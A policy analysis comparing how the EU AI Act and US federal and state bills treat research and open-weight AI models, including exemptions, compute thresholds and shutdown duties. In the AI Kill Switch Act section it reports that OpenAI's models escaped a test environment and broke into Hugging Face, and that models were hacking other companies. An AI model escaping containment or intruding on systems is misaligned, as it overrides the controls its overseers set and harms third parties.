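| Use in the laboratory's own experiments | Yes, if science is the only purpose | None |
| Sharing with another university for research | Probably, on the same condition | None |
| Sharing with a company for use in products | Probably not | Duties for general-purpose models, if the supply is commercial |
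| Publishing a paper without the model | Yes | None |
| Offering a public chatbot demo | Doubtful | Telling users that they are dealing with AI |
| Publishing the weights under a free licence | Not if the release counts as commercial | Copyright policy, training-data summary, cooperation with the authorities |
| A company sells a product built on the model | Not for the company | Duties for AI systems, which fall on the company |

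During training, a laboratory must still obey other EU law, including data protection law. It would also be wise to record its data sources, because writing a training-data summary years later would be difficult without those records. If it plans to publish a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the Commission expects notice before training begins. However, Article 2(8) excludes development work from the Act, and the Act does not explain how this exclusion fits with the Commission's expectation.

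When the researchers use the finished model in their experiments, they arguably put a system into service, and the exemption then depends on Article 2(6). The exemption would end if the university's admissions office used the model to rank applicants, which the Act classifies as high-risk.

Wernick and Meding read Article 2(6) as covering direct use by a research collaborator, so a second university can receive the model for its own experiments. A company that wants the model for its products has a purpose other than research, so the exemption does not cover supplying the model to it, even for free. A paper is neither an AI system nor a model, so publishing one creates no obligations under the Act. But a website where readers can try the model may count as an AI system that the laboratory has made available.

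A laboratory that publicly releases its model's weights needs an exemption that covers publication, because the Commission treats a first public upload as placing the model on the market. Article 2(6) probably does not cover publication, because it mentions only putting into service. Wernick and Meding also conclude that publication falls outside it. Meszaros and colleagues read the clause more broadly and would exempt a system placed on the market solely for research. Even on that reading, a public release would have trouble passing the "sole purpose" test, as Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued in a 2023 paper that Pistillo cites.

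The laboratory's better defence is that it did not act commercially. Under the Commission's Blue Guide to EU product law, which Wernick and Meding discuss, whether an activity is commercial depends partly on how regularly someone supplies products and with what intentions. Non-profit organisations can act commercially, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists usually do not count. Wernick and Meding nevertheless favour a broad reading of "commercial", because the Act protects fundamental rights and its definition of a provider includes public bodies.

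Their argument is persuasive for systems that public authorities use, since a narrow reading would exempt many of them from the Act. It is weaker for a language model that a university publishes once, alongside a paper, and recital 109 also favours the university. The Act is more likely to cover a laboratory that regularly publishes new models with a corporate sponsor.

A research-only licence supports the claim that a model serves science, but it disqualifies the model from the open-source exemption. If an authority then decided that the release was commercial, the laboratory would owe the full documentation. Mozilla, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation published a guide for developers, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), according to Mozilla's *The EU’s AI Act at One Year* (2025). The guide describes full or partial exemptions for models "developed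 for research purposes" or released under a free licence. However, developing a model for research may not be enough to exempt it once its weights are public.

**Adoption by a company.** If a company builds a hiring tool on the published weights, it is responsible for the tool. The laboratory remains the model's provider if its release placed the model on the market. If the laboratory had clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU, the company would become the model's provider instead, according to LexBlog's summary of the guidelines. It is less clear who the provider would be if the laboratory's release was not commercial and the company was the first to supply the model commercially.

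Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, ask whether commercial use of a research model would require someone to check its compliance all the way back to its origin, which they consider practically impossible. Article 2(8) partly answers this by excluding work done before release, so later commercial use should not make the original experiments unlawful. But whoever becomes the provider may need information about the training that only the laboratory has.

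### Too narrow or too easy to abuse

Wernick and Meding have in mind researchers who upload a model to GitHub or Hugging Face with a conference paper, which major machine-learning conferences encourage because it lets others check and extend the work. They fear that university lawyers will advise against publication while the law is unclear, and that company researchers who publish a model could bring a whole development project under the Act too early. They put the chance that the Act will influence research above 50 percent, mainly by analogy with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Bizzaro and Napolitano draw the same parallel, arguing that the GDPR's research provisions created bureaucratic hurdles despite their protective aim.

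These are predictions, not documented cases of researchers withholding models. Wernick and Meding themselves consider research organisations an unlikely enforcement priority. The remaining duties are also modest for an openly licensed language model below the systemic-risk threshold. The burden would be much heavier for a high-risk system, whose provider must manage risks and keep documentation throughout its life. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, do not apply until August 2028.

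Other scholars worry more about abuse. According to Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), Liane Colonna of Stockholm University argued that the proposed Act created opportunities for "regulatory arbitrage" because it overlooked how public and private bodies work together in modern research. Meszaros and colleagues share some of the concern that the exemption is too narrow, but they also describe ways around the rules. In one hypothetical case, a developer splits a diagnostic platform into three systems. It seeks approval for real-world testing of only the image-processing system and keeps the two diagnostic models in the laboratory, where they could benefit from the hospital data without separate approval.

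Meszaros and colleagues expect such schemes to fail in most cases, because the Act applies to systems that affect people in the EU. A company that abuses Article 2(8) can also only delay compliance, since its product must comply before sale. Article 2(6) leaves a more lasting gap because it has no limit on compute or capability. As worded, it would allow a laboratory to keep a very dangerous model for scientific use indefinitely, with no duty under the Act to assess the risks or protect the weights from theft.

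The two groups of critics want different but compatible changes. Wernick and Meding ask the EU to specify when academic publication triggers duties, and to give research organisations the same concessions as small companies. Meszaros and colleagues want clearer definitions of scientific research and real-world conditions, and suggest transparency requirements for projects with private partners. The EU could, for example, protect the publication of low-risk research models while requiring universities to disclose their commercial partners. The Commission has acknowledged requests for guidance on both clauses, especially for pre-clinical research and product development, in a statement reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

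## Licensing and pre-release approval bills in the United States

The EU AI Act lets developers release a model without prior approval, but several American proposals would require a permit or a government test first. The strictest of them would treat publishing a model's weights like any other release and give universities little relief. The AI Kill Switch Act of 2026 would not affect most open-source developers and researchers, but it would not require approval before release. Congress has passed none of these proposals.

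### The licensing debate of 2023

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to revoke the licences of developers that broke safety standards. He also asked the senators not to hold back small companies, researchers and open-source developers working at a smaller scale.

OpenAI made the same distinction later that month in *Governance of superintelligence*, a statement on much more powerful future systems. The statement argued that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. This would exempt models by size, though OpenAI gave no figure for the threshold.

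Meta released its language model LLaMA in February 2023 for download by researchers it approved, and the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, according to MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release*. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee that had heard Altman. In June they wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the release, in a letter that Hawley's office (2023) published. They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of release, what it had done to prevent abuse and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model. They thought Meta should have foreseen that the weights would spread, with or without its permission.

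Meta tried to limit LLaMA to researchers, so a rule that exempted sharing for research might well have covered the release. Within weeks, however, the weights leaked and the model became openly available. The protection such an exemption gives the public therefore depends on recipients keeping the weights secure.

Supporters of open source took the letter as a warning to other developers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a threat in an interview with VentureBeat. In the institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, he argues that open source is an easy target because officials find it hard to control and because some sellers of closed software would like a competitor to disappear.

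Three months after the letter, Blumenthal and Hawley published a short framework for a licensing law. It would have required companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence. The conditions included risk management, testing before release and incident reports. The framework had no exception for open weights or research, so a company would have needed a licence before publishing a model of GPT-4's class. It was less clear whether a university would have needed one, because the framework referred to companies. The senators did not turn the framework into a bill, and a separate bill they introduced in 2025 requires testing instead of a licence.

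### The Center for AI Policy's permits

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington non-profit, published a much more detailed licensing scheme, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, in April 2024. It was model legislation, a draft that members of Congress could adopt. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through it section by section in *RTFB*.

The draft would have created a federal agency to sort models into tiers. Models in the lowest tier, initially those whose final training run took less than 10^24 FLOP, would have faced no restrictions. Developers of models above that threshold would have had to register their training plans in advance, including the maximum compute, the model's purpose and where it would be trained. They would then have had to test the model every month and stop training if it scored 80 percent on any of several standard ability tests.

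A model that reached such a score became "high-concern", as did any model with capabilities at or very near the frontier. Developers of high-concern models needed separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and deployment. Panels of three randomly chosen officials were to decide on applications within 60 days. Applicants could appeal to a board inside the agency and then to the courts.

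The draft would have let developers of specialised tools use a fast-track form of less than two pages. Its examples included fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. The form would have helped a university group that builds weather models, whether or not it published them, but not one that trains general language models. The blogger thezvi objected that eligibility depended too much on a system's purpose and too little on its capabilities, and doubted that image generators belonged on the list.

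For general-purpose models, the only fixed exemption for research and open source was from application fees. A university laboratory's obligations therefore depended on the model. The 8-billion-parameter chemistry model from the previous section, at 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, would have stayed in the lowest tier. The 200-billion-parameter model from the first section, at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would have required registration and monthly tests. If it reached a benchmark limit, the laboratory would have had to stop and apply for permits.

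The laboratory would have needed permits to train the model and to hold its weights, even if it never shared the model. The EU AI Act, by contrast, exempts development before release and purely scientific use. To share the model with other research groups, the laboratory could have applied for a deployment permit limited to those users. Looser standards for such a narrow permit seemed sensible to thezvi, but the draft left most of the standards to the agency.

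**Publishing a high-concern model.** The agency was to score each application for a deployment permit against a list of considerations. The table lists each consideration and what a developer planning to publish the weights could do about it.

| Consideration for a deployment permit | What an open developer could offer |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the model is robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably behaves as intended | Tests of the original version, which users can retrain |
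| A plan for tracing use | Very little once people run their own copies |
| A plan to prevent use in countries without adequate AI safety laws | Very little |
| A plan to stop later changes, such as fine-tuning, from adding risk | Very little |
| A plan to monitor the model and shut it down if necessary | Control over the developer's own service only |
| The danger that the model could speed up AI development or spread by itself | Tests before release |
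| Direct catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or hacking | Tests before release |

The permit for holding weights was also hard to reconcile with open release, because one consideration was how well the applicant limited access to people with permits of their own, and anyone can download publicly posted weights. People who downloaded them also risked prosecution, because the draft made using or improving a frontier model without a permit a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year in prison. Training a model after the agency had refused a permit was a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years. The draft also made developers strictly liable for harm, even if they had taken care, and ruled out openness as a defence.

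One section addressed open models directly. It told officials to weigh the benefits of transparent, collaborative development against the risk that nobody could take an open model off the market if it later proved dangerous, and it barred them from deciding automatically either way. According to thezvi, who supports strict rules for frontier models, this section was inconsistent with the rest of the draft because an open high-concern model would fail most of the considerations. The honest course, thezvi argued, was to make such models illegal.

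Neil Chilson, on the opposite side of the debate, reached a similar reading in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. He wrote that open-source projects would "somehow" have to verify and track all their users and make sure each had a legitimate interest in the model. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's director, called the article misleading. In his *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, he replied that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly, so as not to disadvantage open approaches.

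Chilson's claim was too broad, because the draft did not regulate models in the lowest tier and listed tracing as one of several considerations. But Green-Lowe's reply did not explain how a developer could get a permit for a high-concern model while releasing its weights to the public, and a fee waiver would do little for an applicant who is likely to be refused.

The Center's 2025 rewrite of the draft exempted narrow AI and any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Larger developers would have needed independent auditors to certify their safeguards before a federal office issued a deployment permit. Hardly any university could have spent $1 billion on training, so the threshold would have exempted most academic research, along with most open-source development. A company above the threshold would still have needed a permit to publish its model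 weights.

No member of Congress appears to have introduced either version. The Center closed for lack of money soon after publishing the second, as Kraus reported in *AI Policy Weekly #77*.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data, weights and details of the training. Nobody could deploy such a model without meeting these duties, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

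The bill defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, "including by releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". It has no exception for open models, universities or research.

A developer must take part in the programme before release but doesn't have to pass the tests, so the scheme is not quite a licence. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes it as "pre-market approvals", but the department would have no stated power to refuse approval. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) says more carefully that the bill gives the department no regulatory control over developers, but that compulsory disclosure backed by fines is regulation in practice and would certainly grow into more.

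This leaves a serious gap for open models. If the department found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, it would give the developer a formal report and could recommend measures to contain the risk, but the bill would not stop a developer who had cooperated fully from publishing the weights the next day. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing the tests, so a developer could not be sure when it had done enough to release a model lawfully.

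Someone who wanted to publish the weights of a new model above the threshold would therefore have to join the programme, answer the department's requests and allow the tests before uploading them. Sharing the weights with the department would be a small burden for an open developer, but many developers who publish weights keep their training data private, so having to hand that over might be a greater one.

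Few open models would have been large enough when the senators introduced the bill. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, used less than two-fifths of the threshold, and DeepSeek-V3 about a thirtieth. The university's dense 200-billion-parameter model would cross the line only after training on

10^26 ÷ (6 × 2 × 10^11) ≈ 8.3 × 10^13 tokens,

or about 83 trillion, more than five times the amount in the original example. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

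A university is more likely to come under the bill by modifying someone else's model than by training its own. The bill counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered model as a developer, but does not define the phrase. A laboratory that fine-tuned a very large open model to study how safeguards fail could therefore have the same duties as the company that built it. A limit like the European Commission's one-third compute threshold for modifications would exempt almost every such project.

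The definition also includes people who own a covered model, which might extend to those who hold a copy. The laboratory's best argument would be that the bill covers only models "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and that a model for internal experiments is not for commerce. That argument would be much harder to maintain if the laboratory published the modified weights for people across the country to download. The minimum fine is the same for a graduate student as for Google, so if the laboratory were wrong, thirty days of violation would cost it at least $30 million.

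The bill could also lead to actual licensing later. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to use the test results to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including any licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee the day it was introduced, and the wtfvote.us tracker entry *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no later action. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

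### Why the drafters refused an exemption

The senators' main reason, given in the LLaMA letter, was that open models, "once released to the public, will always be available to bad actors". The Center for AI Policy took the same position shortly before it published its first draft, recommending in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), a response to a federal consultation, that the weights of high-risk models be kept from becoming widely available. Since nobody can recall published weights, exempting open models would remove the pre-release check where it matters most.

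Open developers object that a rule can apply equally to everyone and still forbid what they do. A permit that requires developers to know their users, control modifications and be able to switch the model off would rule out publishing weights, however safe the model is. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warned in the same consultation that without a clear line between models that need special rules and those that do not, open development would become "effectively impossible" in the United States for all but the best-funded developers. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute objected to the Center's draft on constitutional grounds, calling it a system of prior restraint.

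The objection about control is strong against the Center's 2024 draft, and thezvi accepted its factual premise. The disagreement is about how dangerous the models above the threshold are. If they could help cause mass deaths, open developers' inability to meet the conditions is a reason to keep those models closed. If the threshold is too low, the same conditions would ban useful and fairly harmless models, and 10^24 FLOP was a low threshold for starting monthly testing even in 2024.

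The objection is much weaker against the Risk Evaluation Act. An open developer can submit a model for testing as easily as a closed developer can, and the bill does not require anyone to control a model after release. Its fixed compute threshold also gives original developers the clear line that CCIA wanted. Those who modify open models have the best complaint, since they cannot tell from the text whether the bill covers them.

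### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The bill does not require a permit or testing before a model's release. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls. Fines would run up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for disobeying an order.

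CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules, found that a shutdown requirement was among the most controversial parts of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It also found that newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York left the requirement out.

The federal bill would apply only to a company that operates a covered model or a system that includes one, offers it to others through a programming interface, hosted service or "similar mechanism", and earns at least $500 million a year from it, counting affiliates. A model is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices.

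That last test depends on the market as well as the model. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.8 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Leaving aside earlier experiments, the model would cross the line at

$100 million ÷ 30.8 million hours ≈ $3.25 per chip-hour.

If rental prices fell below that, the same model would drop out of the bill without any change in what it can do.

Someone who only publishes a model's weights would probably have no duties, because a download is not obviously a hosted service or anything similar, and a developer who gives a model away is unlikely to earn $500 million from it. A cloud company that runs somebody else's open model could be covered if the model brought in enough revenue. The company would then need an off switch for its own service, but copies elsewhere would keep running.

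The bill explicitly exempts an organisation that operates a model, or makes it available to others, "for personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". At first this would change very little for universities, because no university laboratory is likely to meet the revenue condition. But the Department of Homeland Security would have to revise the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It could lower the revenue threshold, for instance, but the exemption would prevent it from covering a laboratory whose model served only academic purposes.

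Because of the word "only", a laboratory that published its weights under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, might lose the exemption, while a research-only licence would help to keep it. The reverse is true in the EU, where a research-only licence disqualifies a model from the open-source exemption.

When it revises the definitions, Homeland Security must also consider how developers make their weights available. The bill does not specify whether open weights should count for or against including a model. The department could exclude open models because their developers cannot shut down other people's copies, or include them because no one else can either. If included, developers of open models would have a duty they could meet only for models on their own servers.

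Representative Lieu's own concern seems to be closed models. In an August interview reported in his office's *AI Kill Switch bill* (2026), he called for the bill to pass before the end of the year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it by early December.

### The Senate draft of September 2026

In September 2026, Reuters reported that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill to let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This is the proposal closest to a government veto over releases, but its full text is not available outside the negotiations. A company could challenge the government's decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic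 risks. The draft would override state AI laws.

Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the commerce committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, led the talks. They had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The FRONTIER Act, a House proposal from July, would license the organisations that check developers' safety work, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office.

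The Senate draft would cover the most capable models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. The reported terms include no research exemption, and they leave unclear whether coverage would depend on capability alone. If it did, the law would also cover an open model that reached the same level, and its publisher would have to show before release that the design guarded against catastrophic misuse, including by people who retrain the model. A university laboratory would have duties only if it trained or released such a model. If the final text covered only named companies or closed services, it would not apply to most open developers and universities.

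The choice matters more for a power to block releases than for most duties. Officials would have to use that power on an open model before the developer uploads it, so the bill would need to give them notice and enough time to test the model.

OpenAI has also lobbied on this question. According to Forkast, a trade publication, the company wants federal safety rules to apply only to the leading laboratories and to exclude startups and open-weight models. That would go further than its 2023 position, which exempted open-source projects only below a capability threshold. OpenAI's own wording in *AI policy window* is more guarded: America needs both open and closed models, and a federal framework should address frontier risks without "entrenching incumbents". This position is compatible with testing the most capable open models.

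Cruz said in September that his committee might hold a markup, where members amend and vote on a bill, after cancelling one planned for the summer. The negotiators do not appear to have published a text since.

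## Size thresholds in place of exemptions: California, New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers without requiring a permit to train or release a model. Their laws require safety plans, public reports and notice of serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would set similar duties nationally. The heavier duties mostly don't apply to small and academic developers because of their size. New York's law also has a clause for universities.

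### California's SB 1047

These laws grew out of SB 1047, a California bill that never became law. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that August. The final text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, if the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

Before training, the developer of a covered model would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. It would also have had to take reasonable care to install safeguards, and could not have released the model if an unreasonable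 risk remained. No official would have approved the release in advance, but the attorney general could have sued afterwards. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

SB 1047 had no exemption for open weights or universities. Open-weight developers objected most to the shutdown duty and to their responsibility for other people's modifications. Early versions could be read as requiring a developer to shut down copies on machines it did not control, which would have made publishing weights unlawful in practice. Wiener's amendments limited the duty to training runs and to copies and derivatives "controlled by a developer". A developer that published its weights would have needed the ability to shut down its own service, but not other people's copies.

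A separate threshold determined when fine-tuning made someone the developer of a new covered model. The fine-tuning had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations and, under an August amendment, cost more than $10 million. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the compute condition alone corresponds to

3 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 1.2 × 10^13 tokens,

or about 12 trillion, roughly four-fifths of the text that Meta used to train the original. Meta's reported chip-hours imply that this much computing would take about 24 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, so it would cost less than $10 million only if an hour cost less than about 41 cents. At 2024 prices, the compute condition already excluded nearly everyone whom the cost condition was meant to reassure.

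The threshold protected people who fine-tuned models below it, but the original developer remained responsible for the results. Those versions still counted as derivatives of the original model, and its developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Meta and other open-weight developers argued that they could not be responsible for what strangers did with downloaded models. Wiener softened the standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", which meant acting as a careful developer would rather than guaranteeing safety. But a careful developer might still have concluded that it should not publish a very capable model whose safeguards anyone could remove.

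Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in an August 2024 opinion piece that the bill would hurt university research by discouraging companies from publishing the models that researchers depend on. She also objected to its "kill switch", though the amendments had largely dealt with that point. The $100 million cost condition meant that the bill's direct duties would not apply to almost any university project. But the bill did not address her concern about access, since universities that never train a covered model could still lose access to one if its developer decided not to publish it. That concern was a prediction, however, and the bill's supporters could reply that its duties did not apply to any open model then available.

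Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) attributes the veto to the bill's breadth and its failure to track risk closely enough. In his veto message, Newsom criticised the size threshold itself. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, so a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. This objection differs from the one open-weight developers made, and acting on it would widen the law to cover more small developers.

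### California's SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, succeeded largely because it was less demanding. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that SB 53 and similar bills in New York and Michigan dropped some of SB 1047's most disputed provisions, including liability for developers. Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

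SB 53 keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations but removes the cost condition. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short transparency report with each new model. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.

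SB 53 does not impose a shutdown duty or ban the release of dangerous models, so it avoids most of the conflict with open weights. It also counts fine-tuning towards the 10^26-operation threshold only if the developer does it itself. A laboratory that downloads a very large open model and retrains it with little compute therefore does not become a frontier developer.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) confirms that California has no exemption for universities. Universities have had little need for one so far because of the compute threshold. If a university did cross that threshold, the revenue test could put it in the same tier as OpenAI even if it earned nothing from AI. The test counts gross revenue from any source, and a large research university can take in several billion dollars a year from tuition, grants and hospitals.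 A well-funded startup with few customers would stay in the lower tier.

### CalCompute

SB 53 also aims to give researchers computing power, which an exemption cannot do. It creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research and for developers who cannot afford enough computing power of their own. The consortium is to include representatives of universities, labour organisations and other groups, and should try to place the cluster within the University of California. The state's Government Operations Agency must send the legislature a plan by 1 January 2027.

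The provision takes effect only if the legislature provides money for it, and a plan is still a long way from a working cluster. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents CalCompute as a sign that safety and innovation can support each other. Its practical value to researchers will depend on its size and on who gets time on it. At the rate at which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a cluster of 1,000 H100 chips would need about nine years for a single run of 10^26 operations:

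8.1 × 10^7 chip-hours ÷ 1,000 chips ≈ 81,000 hours.

A cluster of that size would be useful for fine-tuning and studying existing models, work that the frontier laws don't regulate. A university would need a far larger cluster to train a frontier model.

### New York's RAISE Act and its university clause

New York's legislature passed a stricter law in June 2025. The original text of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to a developer that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such models. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million. A large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included making a model available for copying and modification, so an open-weight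 developer would have had to judge the risk before publishing.

The university clause was in the definition of a large developer, which excluded accredited colleges and universities "to the extent" that they were doing academic research. Since all the duties fell on large developers, their academic research was exempt from the whole law.

Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a law closer to California's SB 53. According to MultiState, she reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with SB 53 or veto it, then agreed to a compromise with the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores. She signed the Act in December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments removed the ban on unsafe deployment and the rule on distilled models, and replaced the spending test with California's two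 tiers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amended text, which the New York State Senate (2026) published as S. 8828, keeps the university clause but moves it to a separate section on exceptions. The law does not apply to accredited colleges and universities "in New York state" to the extent that they are engaging in academic research on AI models. The original clause had no geographical limit. It would have exempted a private university in Massachusetts that trains a frontier model and runs it partly in New York, but the amended law covers that university.

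Public universities may be outside the law for another reason. A frontier developer must be a "person", and the definition of "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that it covers only nongovernmental entities. On that reading, state universities anywhere in the country have no duties under the law, and the clause mainly helps private colleges in New York.

The amendments also exempt Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that runs shared computing facilities for New York's universities. MultiState reports that the state's 2025 budget gave Empire AI $90 million in capital grants. Unlike the exemption for colleges, Empire AI's does not depend on academic research. The legislature may have named it separately because a consortium with its own legal identity is not itself an accredited college. Another university consortium would have to argue that its members'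 exemption extends to the joint body.

The law does not define academic research. Training a model and studying it would clearly qualify. Publishing the weights with a paper probably would too, since publication is an ordinary part of academic work, though a court could treat a public download page as a separate activity. A university that sold access to the model would lose the exemption for the sales but keep it for the research, because the words "to the extent" allow the exemption to cover only some of an institution's activities. The EU's research exemption is harder to apply in part, because it requires a system's sole purpose to be science.

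For universities that the clause does not cover, the consequences are fairly mild. A frontier developer in the lower tier must publish basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The main penalty clause, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, applies only to large frontier developers, as does California's. A small developer or university that ignored its duties would be breaking the law, but neither state's attorney general could fine it under these acts.

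### Illinois SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in early July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law to follow the same template, with definitions and thresholds close to California's and New York's. The threshold for large developers is again $500 million in annual revenue, according to *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* by the law firm McDermott.

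Illinois also requires large developers to have an annual audit by an independent third party. The requirement starts in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law begins to apply, and violations carry the same maximum fines as in New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can take up a large share of a small organisation's budget, so the revenue threshold matters more in Illinois than in California. An independent open-weight developer with $501 million in revenue would have to pay for an audit every year, but one with $400 million would not.

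Dunne (2026), of George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, argues that the three laws look like a deliberately coordinated set because each builds on the same scope and core duties. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute compares the three laws and defends their common approach. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

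### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and those in a higher tier also have all the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new or substantially modified model; incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
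| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Safety framework; annual independent audit; registration; regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

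The revenue and spending tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates. A developer has to meet both to move up a tier. No developer would need a licence for a model.

The FRONTIER Act's lowest tier is new, and compute alone brings a developer into it. In June, the Act's two sponsors had released a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out that a company needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer under that draft. A company could therefore have spent billions on a frontier model without having a frontier developer's obligations until its revenue passed that threshold.

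The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open weights or universities; its sponsors rely on size thresholds instead. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (2026), *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Republican cosponsor Scott Franklin said the bill focuses on the handful of companies that build the most powerful models and lets smaller innovators avoid unnecessary red tape. This is true of the audits and assessments, but the lowest tier sets a minimum size only for the training run, not for the developer.

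Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds every two years but could only raise them. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that a definition that is too broad imposes needless rules on fairly harmless models, while one that is too narrow misses dangerous ones. The Act would let officials correct only the first error. If better methods allowed someone to build an equally dangerous model with 3 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. The one-way rule gives small open-weight developers fairly strong assurance that officials will not extend the duties to them later.

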